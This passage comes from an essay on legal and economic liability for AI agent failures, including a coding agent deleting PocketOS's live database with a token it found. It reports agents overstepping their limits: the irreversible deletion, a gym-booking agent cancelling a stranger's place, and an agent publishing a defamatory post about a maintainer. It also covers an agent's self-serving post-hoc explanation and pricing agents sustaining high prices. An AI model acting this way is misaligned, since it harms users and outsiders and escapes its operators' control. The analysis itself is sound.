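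An exclusion may also lead the richer firm to demand a higher liability cap from its vendor, or to stop using the agent for risky work. A small firm has less power to negotiate. Before they hand over their books, its clients can ask for proof that its insurance covers AI mistakes, but an outsider harmed by the agent has no chance to ask.

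## One deleted database under each category

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Four companies were in a position to prevent it. Anthropic developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the vendor Anysphere built the coding agent Cursor on that model. PocketOS deployed the agent, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database. No court appears to have ruled on the event, so lawyers could still argue for any of the three categories.

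### The founder's account

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X that weekend. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test version of the software). When a login credential did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says Railway never warned the company that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

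The volume also held its own backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules. This explanation, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and may produce what is likely to please the user. Also, the rule that the agent quoted prohibits only destructive "git commands", which manage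 code, so it does not cover deleting a storage volume.

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. He also accepted some responsibility, telling a critic that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*.

### What the companies said and changed

Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery in a post on 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's account, in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points.

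The first is the token. Crane says every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious. These limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even a limited token might have been able to delete the live database.

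They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026) that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the problem. An ordinary human mistake therefore prolonged the outage, which lasted more than 30 hours.

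Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Within a week, Railway had added the same delay there, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the incident as the reason. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make its token choices clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

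Each company could have taken at least one precaution:

- **Anthropic** could have trained the model to stop and ask before taking a step it could not undo.
- **Anysphere** could have made Cursor require a person's approval. This was harder than it sounds, because the agent used a general tool for sending web requests, so Cursor would have had to recognise the danger from the request's contents.
- **Railway** could have delayed the deletion, offered tokens limited to one kind of task, and kept customers' backups outside the volume.
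- **PocketOS** could have kept the token off the computer and stored a recent copy of its data with another company.

Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, observes that security specialists recommended such controls decades before AI agents existed.

### As a product defect

PocketOS could sue Anysphere, arguing that Cursor should not have let its agent destroy data without approval. *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the same argument. PocketOS could also sue Anthropic as the maker of a defective component, but it would have to show that different training would have stopped the agent.

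PocketOS could most easily prove that a safer design was possible in a claim against Railway. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, so the company could hardly argue that a delay was impractical. The repair made after the incident would help PocketOS less, because federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of a defect or negligence. If they did, companies might hesitate to fix a danger for fear of losing a lawsuit. Railway would also argue that hosting is a service, not a product.

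Crane compared PocketOS to a driver who pays for airbags and discovers in a crash that the car has none. But a crash injures people, whereas PocketOS lost only data, working time and perhaps customers, so the economic loss rule would probably defeat its claim. Even if it did not, most states would reduce the damages because PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

A claim that Anysphere misled its customers might avoid the rule. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. Anysphere would reply that by writing "can", it did not promise that the guardrails would always work.

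If PocketOS won, the defendant's general liability insurer would probably refuse to pay because the standard policy excludes electronic data. The defendant's errors-and-omissions policy would be more likely to cover the judgment, even though the complaint described a product defect.

### As a service error

PocketOS could instead argue that Anysphere or Railway had provided poor service. Courts rarely hold software companies to a professional standard of care, so the outcome would depend mostly on PocketOS's contracts with the two companies.

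Cursor's *Terms of Service*, as of September 2026, provide the agent "as is" and limit Anysphere's liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A customer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. Larger customers may have separate agreements. The terms also make users bear all the risks of relying on the agent's suggestions. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, traces this provision to June 2025.

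Under another clause, customers assume the risk of data loss if they turn on a feature that runs the agent's code without asking anyone. Crane says that the agent never asked for confirmation, but does not say whether PocketOS had turned this feature on. If it had, Anysphere has a strong defence. Otherwise, PocketOS can argue that Cursor should have held the command for approval, although the cap would still apply.

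Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes liability for lost data and caps other liability at twelve months' fees. PocketOS may have had different terms. For a customer paying only the $20 monthly base fee in Railway's *Pricing Plans*, a similar cap would be $240. The enterprise agreement also gives customers a credit for outages caused by defects in Railway's service. For a thirty-hour outage, about 4% of a month, the credit would be 25% of the monthly fee, or $5 on a $20 fee.

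Railway's cap does not apply to gross negligence, which California courts define as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. PocketOS could cite Crane's claim that Railway was promoting a tool for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. Railway would answer that it offered narrower tokens and kept the disaster backups that saved the data. A court would probably find that these measures showed at least some care.

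If PocketOS used Claude only through its Cursor subscription, it had no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic's liability cap does not bind it. But Anthropic had also promised PocketOS nothing. Under Anthropic's terms, its customer, here Anysphere, decides where human review is appropriate.

The supplier's errors-and-omissions policy might pay whatever the supplier owed, which could be a few hundred dollars. PocketOS's own errors-and-omissions policy would not cover PocketOS's losses.

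### As a data incident

Under the data category, PocketOS has almost nobody to sue. No outsider obtained the renters' details, so American breach laws would not require PocketOS to notify anyone, although a European regulator could treat even a temporary loss of personal records as a breach. Computer-access law does not fit well either, because PocketOS's own agent used the company's valid token. Priebe calls the command "unauthenticated", but Crane and Abdelwahab describe a request that carried the token. Obeying a command without a token would be a security failure by Railway, while obeying one with a valid token looks more like normal operation.

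Even if Railway had broken the security promise in its enterprise agreement, the customer's only remedy for an uncorrected failure would be to end the contract.

This category matters mainly for PocketOS's own cyber insurance, which could pay for rebuilding records and for lost income. The main obstacle is that the policy may cover only unauthorized access, and the agent used a valid token. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) notes that a policy may still cover a network interruption, so PocketOS would do best with one that covers accidental outages. Such policies often pay only after the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage, but this one lasted much longer.

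Crane does not mention insurance. Infosecurity Magazine advises businesses to ask before renewal whether their policy sets a lower limit for AI losses. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue others, but any liability caps in the customer's contracts also bind the insurer. PocketOS's insurer could therefore recover little from Anysphere or Railway, and would have little power to make either more careful.

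### The car-rental businesses

The rental businesses had a contract only with PocketOS, so they would most naturally claim that it had failed to provide the service they paid for. Some newer customers could also complain that the payment system was still billing them, even though their accounts were missing from the old backup that PocketOS first restored.

PocketOS's errors-and-omissions policy might pay these claims even if no policy paid for the company's own loss. A broad AI exclusion could remove that cover because an AI agent caused the failure.

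The rental businesses could also try to sue Anysphere, Railway or Anthropic. They never agreed to those companies' liability caps, but the economic loss rule would probably defeat their claims too. PocketOS could therefore owe money to many customers while recovering only a few hundred dollars from its suppliers, although its contracts may also cap what it owes. A rental business that lost $2,000 on a Saturday might decide that even suing PocketOS isn't worth the cost.

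These businesses could have taken the easy precaution of saving a copy of the next few days' bookings every evening. Crane rebuilt some reservations from calendars, so businesses that had linked their bookings to a calendar already had a partial backup. The people who had reserved cars were outsiders and had no such option. If a car was not available, they would have to complain to the rental business.

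### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions, not estimates of PocketOS's losses. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent will delete a deployer's database, and that the deletion would cost $400,000. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. Each of three precautions would prevent it completely:

- The host delays deletions, for $300 a year.
- The vendor requires confirmation, for $500 a year.
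- The deployer narrows the agent's access and keeps separate backups, for $1,500 a year.

The best result is for the host to spend $300. The table shows what each party expects to pay if nobody takes a precaution, and who then has a reason to act. It assumes the parties do not pay one another for precautions.

| Who bears the loss | Vendor expects to pay | Host expects to pay | Deployer expects to pay | Who acts | Is the cheapest precaution taken? |
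|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, in full | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | Vendor, for $500 | No |
| Vendor up to a $2,400 annual fee, uninsured deployer for the rest | $24 | $0 | $3,976 | Deployer, for $1,500 | No |
| Deployer, without insurance | $0 | $0 | $4,000 | Deployer, for $1,500 | No |
| Deployer, with full insurance at a fixed premium | $0 | $0 | $0 beyond the premium | Nobody | No |
| Host, in full | $0 | $4,000 | $0 | Host, for $300 | Yes |

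The first row is roughly what product law would produce if the economic loss rule did not apply. The vendor prevents the loss but spends $200 more than the host would have. The second row resembles a service contract with a liability cap. Requiring confirmation would cost the vendor $500 and save it only $24. The cap would have to reach $50,000, almost 21 times the annual fee, before the vendor had a financial reason to require it.

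In the third row, the deployer has no claim against anyone and protects itself at five times the host's cost. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, also took his own precautions after a coding agent deleted the site's database. Chandler reports that Grigorev added backups, daily backup tests and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent.

In the fourth row, the deletion is a data incident and a cyber policy covers the full loss, so the deployer saves nothing by being careful. With a deductible, the deployer would have reason to spend $1,500 on precautions only if the deductible exceeded $150,000, which a small company might be unable to pay. A discount for good backups would work better, provided the insurer could check them for less than $2,500.

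None of the three categories, as they usually apply, produces the outcome in the table's last row. A deployer that bears the loss could pay the host to add a delay, and any price between $300 and $1,500 would benefit both, but the deployer must first know that the delay is missing. PocketOS could easily have assumed that the protection on Railway's dashboard applied everywhere. The table also leaves out reputation, which may explain why Railway added the delay so quickly even though its contracts probably limited what it owed.

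The results change if some precautions work only together. Suppose a confirmation request alerts staff to a deletion but does not stop it, and a delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Together these precautions cost $800 and prevent the loss. The deployer's $1,500 precaution still works by itself.

A fully liable vendor would now gain nothing by spending $500 alone. The host does not act because it owes nothing, and the deployer does not act because it expects full compensation. No one prevents the loss unless the vendor pays the host to add the delay. If an uninsured deployer bears the loss instead, it spends $1,500 to prevent it, so the rule that was more expensive in the table becomes the better one. If the vendor and host split the loss equally, each would have an expected cost of $2,000. Both would then gain by acting together, but neither would act if it expected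 the other not to.

Who has reason to take precautions also depends on the size of the loss, which may have been far below $400,000 because Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days. If a deletion costs $40,000, the expected loss is only $400 a year, and the host's $300 delay is the only precaution worth taking. A fully liable vendor would rather pay $400 in expected claims than spend $500 on confirmation, and an uninsured deployer would rather risk the loss than spend $1,500.

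## Whether some failures leave no party with a reason to prevent them

PocketOS lost its own data, so it had a reason to keep better backups whatever the terms of its contracts. Other agent failures harm people who had no way to prevent them. If those people cannot make anyone pay for the harm, perhaps nobody has a reason to prevent the next failure.

### The argument

The case for thinking that this happens has four premises:

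1. Parties take care in proportion to the loss they expect to bear.
2. Each legal category covers only some losses and some claimants.
3. Some agent failures cause losses that no category covers.
4. Neither general negligence law, contract nor insurance returns those losses to a party able to prevent them.

If all four are true, some harms that are worth preventing will fall into an incentive gap.

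Suppose a marketing company lets an AI agent correct business listings on an online map. The agent confuses an open café with a closed one of the same name and marks the open one as permanently closed. The café loses $8,000 in sales before its owner notices. If the agent makes five mistakes like this a year, local businesses lose $40,000. The company could prevent all five mistakes by phoning each business before reporting it closed, which would cost $6,000 a year. The calls would cost less than the losses they prevent, but the company may save nothing by making them.

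### Care and expected losses

The argument depends only on the claim that a party expecting to bear none of a loss has no financial reason to prevent it. The stronger claim, that care rises in proportion to expected losses, is not literally true, because a party that bears half of a loss may take no precaution at all.

Lawmakers often assume the same. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, argues that the risk of liability makes people act carefully and that immunity discourages care. The evidence is mixed. Economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that traffic deaths rose in American states that limited drivers' liability to one another, but other researchers have disputed the effect.

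The best objection is that companies also act to protect their reputations and their own property, as Railway's quick repair after the PocketOS deletion suggests. But a company's reputation suffers only if people learn what it did. The café's owner may never find out who changed the listing, and the marketing company's clients have no reason to leave because they lose nothing.

### Losses outside the categories

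One objection to the second premise is that the categories overlap, as they did for the PocketOS deletion, and a claimant needs to succeed under only one. This helps people who have suffered an injury, hired a professional or lost personal data, but it doesn't help the café. Nothing physical broke, the café was not the marketing company's client, and the agent had permission to edit listings and exposed nobody's data.

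A stronger objection to the argument is that American law also offers many claims outside the three categories. The owner of a computer can sue someone who interferes with it. However, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of critical emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. A business can also sue over a false statement that harms its trade, but it usually has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The café would have a better case if the marketing company had ignored repeated complaints about wrong listings, so the premise holds better for occasional mistakes than for persistent ones.

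### Negligence, contract and insurance

Ordinary negligence law is the most serious challenge to the argument because it applies without a special category. Under California's general rule, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause to others by failing to use ordinary care. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Negligence may also be easier to prove than it seems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the violation without examining the software.

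This reply works when an agent injures someone or damages property. But negligence requires a duty of care, and under the economic loss rule courts generally find no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. So the marketing company could be clearly careless and still owe the café nothing.

Contract law does not help the café, because it has no contract with the marketing company. The marketing company's liability insurer pays only what the company owes, and the company owes the café nothing. The café's own policy might cover lost income, but that cover usually requires physical damage to the premises. Even if the café's insurer paid, it would have no better claim against the marketing company than the café has.

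### What AB 316 forbids defendants to argue

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, may seem to close the gap. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If the accounting firm's agent deletes a client's invoices, neither the firm nor the vendor can escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own.

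The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed defence of its chatbot. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still raise every other defence, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records. They can argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

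A vendor cannot argue that its agent decided by itself to delete the original invoices, but it can make the similar argument that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do so. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how broadly the court describes the event. Hardly anyone could predict that particular deletion, but everyone in the business knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong files. Yao accepts that the broader description helps to establish a duty of care. However, neither that description nor AB 316 settles how to divide the fault between a developer, a vendor and a user.

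The statute also creates no new claim. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their cases. A Californian café would still lose under the economic loss rule, which does not depend on whether the agent acted autonomously. AB 316 may matter more in future, since companies that give their agents more independence cannot expect to use it as an excuse.

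### An error that costs an outsider only money

The café case is the first of six tests of the argument. The marketing company is best able to prevent the mistake, because it can make the calls and decide what the agent may change. It has almost no reason to act unless the map company threatens to suspend its account, and five mistakes among thousands of corrections are unlikely to prompt such a threat. The map company could ask the café before publishing the change. It wants its map to be accurate, but one wrong listing among millions makes little difference to its users.

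Nippon Life's pending lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest real dispute to the map agent case, because the insurer is also an outsider that lost only money. But in the lawsuit, ChatGPT gave advice and a person filed the documents, whereas the map agent acts by itself.

### A loss too small to sue over

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes the Australian fitness-class booking, in which the loss was tiny. A man called Andrew was fourth on a waiting list. His agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude through the open-source program OpenClaw, reported that it had cancelled the place of the person at the top, moving Andrew up to third. The booking software checked the identity of anyone who made a reservation or joined a list, but not of anyone who cancelled. Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but the software did not allow it to add someone else to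 the list, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back.

Reports differ on how far Andrew prompted the cancellation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes it as the agent's response to his request to move up the list. The Next Web says it happened before he asked, while the agent was testing what it could do. This would matter in court, because a person who asks to jump a queue has more reason to expect someone will lose a place. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, listed Andrew, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the booking company as possible defendants, and said it was not settled in Australian law which of them would be liable.

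The booking company was best able to prevent the harm. Its software already made the necessary check twice and only had to make it a third time. The company has some reason to fix such flaws, since gyms could move to another supplier. But nobody appears to have told the stranger, who therefore could not complain. Andrew could also have required the agent to ask before acting. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, recommended such reviews, particularly where an agent might affect other people.

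Andrew had the agent write to the software company about the flaw, more out of conscience than because of the law. Conscience is a real reason for care, but an unreliable one, because another user might have kept quiet and enjoyed the class.

Victims of small harms can sometimes sue together. If agents cause 10,000 people to lose a $20 gym place each, the total loss is $200,000. But 10,000 different users may have caused it, leaving the victims no single user to sue. A group claim could work better against one booking company whose flaw affected them all, provided that the victims discovered the flaw and their contracts with the gyms did not rule out such a claim.

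### An operator nobody can identify

Suppose a deployer's agent has a 2% chance each year of making a small company's website fail by checking prices too often. The failure would cost the company $20,000, and the deployer could prevent it by spending $100 to limit the agent's requests. If the deployer were certain to be identified and the company had a valid claim, the deployer would expect to pay $400 a year and would spend the $100. With only a 5% chance of being identified, the deployer expects to pay $20 a year and does nothing.

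*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent's owner is difficult to identify. The victim sees the agent's messages or traffic but not the account behind it. The company hosting the model has records of the account but does not see what the agent does elsewhere. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the connection emerged only when the victim's investigation was combined with OpenAI's.

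Chocron and colleagues propose giving the agent something distinctive to read. A police force or a platform's abuse team, for example, could put an unusual reference code in a support message. The agent would pass the message to its model, and the model's host could search its records from a narrow period for the code to find the account running the agent. In their tests, these codes identified the right account almost every time when the operator was not trying to evade them. An operator who wanted to hide could rewrite incoming messages to remove the codes, so for these operators the researchers vary the substance of what the agent reads, such as the combination of subject and layout on a web page. Removing that would also make the agent worse at its task.

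The method only works while the agent is still reading what its victims write. If the agent has crashed the website and moved on, nobody can plant a code for it to find. The model's host also has to keep records and cooperate, and if operators use several hosts, an investigator may have to ask each one. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can already trace individual incidents, using platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they worry that agents will produce more incidents than investigators can handle. A small company that has lost $20,000 may already find an investigation too expensive.

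The model's host could help more than anyone except the operator, because it can warn the operator or suspend the account. But it usually has no legal duty to the victim, so its main reasons for helping are its reputation and any legal order it receives.

### An operator without assets and a model anyone can download

Tracing through a host fails completely when the operator runs a model on a private computer, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this situation from their method. For example, a student with $1,000 in savings might download a free model and use it to run an agent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent will break into somebody's system and cause $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $500. The student could prevent this by restricting the agent's internet access, which would take $40 worth of effort. But the student can lose at most $1,000, so the expected liability is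 only $10, even if the student is certain to be identified. Shavell's analysis of people who cannot pay predicts that the student will not bother. Criminal law adds little incentive, because the student did not intend the break-in.

The model's developer has more money. It could have trained the model to be more cautious before releasing it, but it cannot monitor or withdraw the copies afterwards. Users can also retrain the model to remove its restraints. To recover from the developer, the victim would have to prove that the model was defective when it was released and overcome the economic loss rule. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model that runs in the cloud, a question with no settled answer. The victim in that case can at least look for a business and a cloud company with assets, but the student's victim has neither to pursue.

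This leaves the owners of the systems the agent might enter. They bear the loss, so they have a strong reason to protect themselves, but none of them knows whose system the agent will enter. If 1,000 owners each spend $200 on better security, they spend $200,000 to stop something the student could have prevented for $40. Better security also keeps out other attackers, so the money isn't wasted, but the reason to prevent this harm still falls on the owners rather than on the student, who could do it for far less.

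### Two agents that each work as designed

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking more than $1 million for a textbook about flies. Each seller's software correctly followed the pricing rule its owner had set. One set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by roughly 1.27 (0.998 × 1.27), and the higher price eventually passed $23 million.

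That mistake mainly harmed the sellers, who could not sell a book at such a price and so had a reason to set a maximum. The problem is harder when the combined result is profitable. In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. The same year, Sara Fish and colleagues reported experiments in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices high in a simulated market without being told to cooperate.

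Customers lose money in such a market, but no product is defective and no data has leaked. American competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but two programs that only respond to each other may not have made an agreement. Either seller could prevent the harm by telling its agent to compete harder. But both sellers profit from the high prices, as does the vendor whose agent produces them, so all three have a reason to leave things as they are.

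Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the law fails to identify human fault when several agents interact. In their example, a user asks one agent for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They argue that no court can hold the agents liable and that the user's instruction was too general to prove fault. They propose that courts examine each system's goals, its ability to predict harm and its safeguards to trace the result back to human choices. This could show that a developer was at fault for building agents without any safeguard against copying. It would help less with the pricing agents, because it might show only that each seller wanted a profit.

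### The attack on a software maintainer

An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down, the agent replied in February 2026 with a link to a blog post accusing him of "prejudice" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

The operator later came forward but stayed anonymous. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account, which quotes the operator. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included instructions not to back down and to "call things out". The operator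 left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person pretending to be an AI wrote it. The operator's account may be untrue, since no outsider can check it.

Of the six failures, this one fits the most familiar legal claim, defamation. Someone who publishes a false and damaging statement of fact about a private person can be liable if they were at least careless. In California, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing that the agent wrote the post by itself. The operator could still argue that nobody would expect a coding agent to attack a person, but that is harder to believe of an agent instructed never to back down. Yao would ask how much independence the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs.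 Yao would also consider holding the developer or deployer liable if the system could publish damaging claims without review.

If Shambaugh sued, a court might treat the accusation of prejudice as an opinion, which American law protects. He would also have to identify the operator. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then ask a judge to order a website to identify them, but judges usually want evidence first that the claim is serious. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no company had a full record of what the agent was doing. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, could suspend it, but federal law largely protects websites from liability for what their users publish.

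The operator could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else, by reading a thousand-word post before it appeared. Defamation law gave the operator a reason to do so, but anonymity weakened that reason.

### How the failures compare

The grades in the table apply to the party best able to prevent each failure.

| Failure | Party best able to prevent it | That party's reason | Grade | Evidence |
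|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wrongly lists a café as closed | The marketing company that deployed it | It owes the café nothing and its clients lose nothing | No reason | Predicted |
| An agent cancels a stranger's place on a waiting list | The booking-software company | Gyms may leave if they hear about the flaw | Weak reason | Happened in Australia |
| An unidentified operator's agent overloads a website | The operator | There is a small chance that someone will trace the agent | Weak reason | Tracing is hard in practice; the effect on care is predicted |
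| A student's agent, running on a downloaded model, breaks into a system | The student | The student has little to lose, so the system's owner bears the loss | Reason falls on the wrong party | Predicted |
| Two pricing agents keep prices high | Either seller | Both sellers profit | No reason | Found with simpler pricing software and in experiments with language models |
| An agent attacks a software maintainer | The operator | The maintainer could sue, if he could identify the operator | Weak reason | Happened in 2026 |

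The two incidents involving agents show that outsiders can suffer harm without receiving compensation. They are weaker evidence of an incentive gap, which also requires that someone skipped a worthwhile precaution because they had no reason to take it. The booking company's missing check looks like an oversight, which might have happened even if the company were fully liable. The MJ Rathbun case fits the argument better, because the operator kept the agent running after learning what it had done.

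The pricing studies come closest to demonstrating the gap, because the sellers gain from the outcome that harms their customers. The café and student examples apply real legal rules to invented failures. The argument is therefore sound for some failures, but nobody has measured how common they are or how much they cost.

### The suit against five AI companies

If victims cannot or will not sue for damages, someone else may be able to act for them. Four organisations are trying to do this on a large scale. They sued five AI companies on 12 November 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including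 computer systems.

The complaint includes incidents that few victims would take to court alone. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other claimants say that one agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and that another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Grouping such incidents makes them harder to dismiss as trivial.

Like the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, the organisations say they were injured by having to put aside other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. Environmental groups have used the same statute against Exxon Mobil over plastic waste, another harm spread across very many people. In *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

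A ban on new models would be a poor substitute for damages for most of the failures in the table. Damages make a company pay more when its agents cause more harm, whereas this ban would treat careful and careless companies alike. It would also leave existing models in use, so the marketing company's agent could go on mislabelling cafés. An order to contain agents properly during tests would deal more directly with incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

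A ban makes more sense for the catastrophe that the organisations fear most. Their complaint cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No company could pay for harm on that scale, so the prospect of damages cannot give a developer enough reason to take care, just as it could not for the student with $1,000.

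### Whether public enforcement can replace damages claims

Public officials have more options than the four organisations. Under California's unfair competition law, the attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which private claimants cannot, and they don't have to find a victim who lost enough money to sue. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm which consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and a small harm to many people can count as substantial. It could therefore investigate the loss of 10,000 gym places. Compensating the people who lost them would be harder, because in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of obtaining refunds.

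More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face case, according to Axios. A company that expects such attention has a reason to prevent intrusions even if the victim, like Hugging Face, chooses not to sue.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that regulation works better when injurers cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when the parties know more about the risk than a regulator does. It adds that liability costs less to run because courts become involved only after harm occurs. By this reasoning, public enforcement is better suited to harms that are small or are caused by unidentified operators or people without assets.

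Officials would face some of the same obstacles as the victims. They can demand records that a private person cannot easily obtain, but they cannot fine an operator they never find, and fining a student with $1,000 would be no more useful than suing that student for damages. They would do better to act against companies they can find and that can pay, such as a booking company that leaves an obvious flaw open or a model's host that ignores reports of abuse. Officials would also have difficulty with the two pricing agents, because the sellers may not have broken any rule.

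Officials also have to choose their cases. The attorneys general responded to an intrusion that made international news, and the Federal Trade Commission oversees businesses across the economy. Neither is likely to spend months investigating a marketing company whose agent wrongly closes five cafés a year.

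## Proposals for who should bear the loss

Neither private lawsuits nor public enforcement gives the marketing company much reason to stop its agent from wrongly closing cafés. Lawmakers could give it more reason by changing who pays for the harm, but a rule that makes developers more careful may make deployers less careful, or stop people from using agents that do more good than harm.

### A model of developers and experts

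*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this choice in an economic model. An expert, such as an accountant, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays the expert but sometimes harms a client. An AI system recommends one of them. Its advice is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes only some hallucinations.

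If the expert has to compensate the client, the expert checks the AI's output whenever that is worth the effort. The developer spends nothing on extra reliability, because it owes no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the developer has to compensate the client, it invests in reliability, though less than would be best overall. The expert then often checks too little, because only their reputation is at stake. Some experts who care a lot about their reputation may avoid the AI because they know they would not bother to check its output.

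De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to check. Once the technology is reliable enough, making the developer liable is always better.

Their illustrative values can be read as thousands of dollars. Suppose an accountant asks an AI system whether a client can claim a tax deduction. Claiming it earns the accountant $4,000. There is a 30% chance that the law does not allow it, in which case the client loses $20,000 and the accountant loses $4,000 from damage to their reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The net gain in the table is what remains after subtracting all harm, the cost of checking and the developer's extra spending.

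| Reliability before extra investment | Who is liable | Does the accountant check? | Final reliability | Chance of harm | Net gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Accountant | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | $1,120 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | $987 |
| 80% | Accountant | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | $2,044 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | $2,189 |
| 90% | Accountant | No | 90% | 1.5% | $2,360 |
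| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 0.3% | $2,601 |

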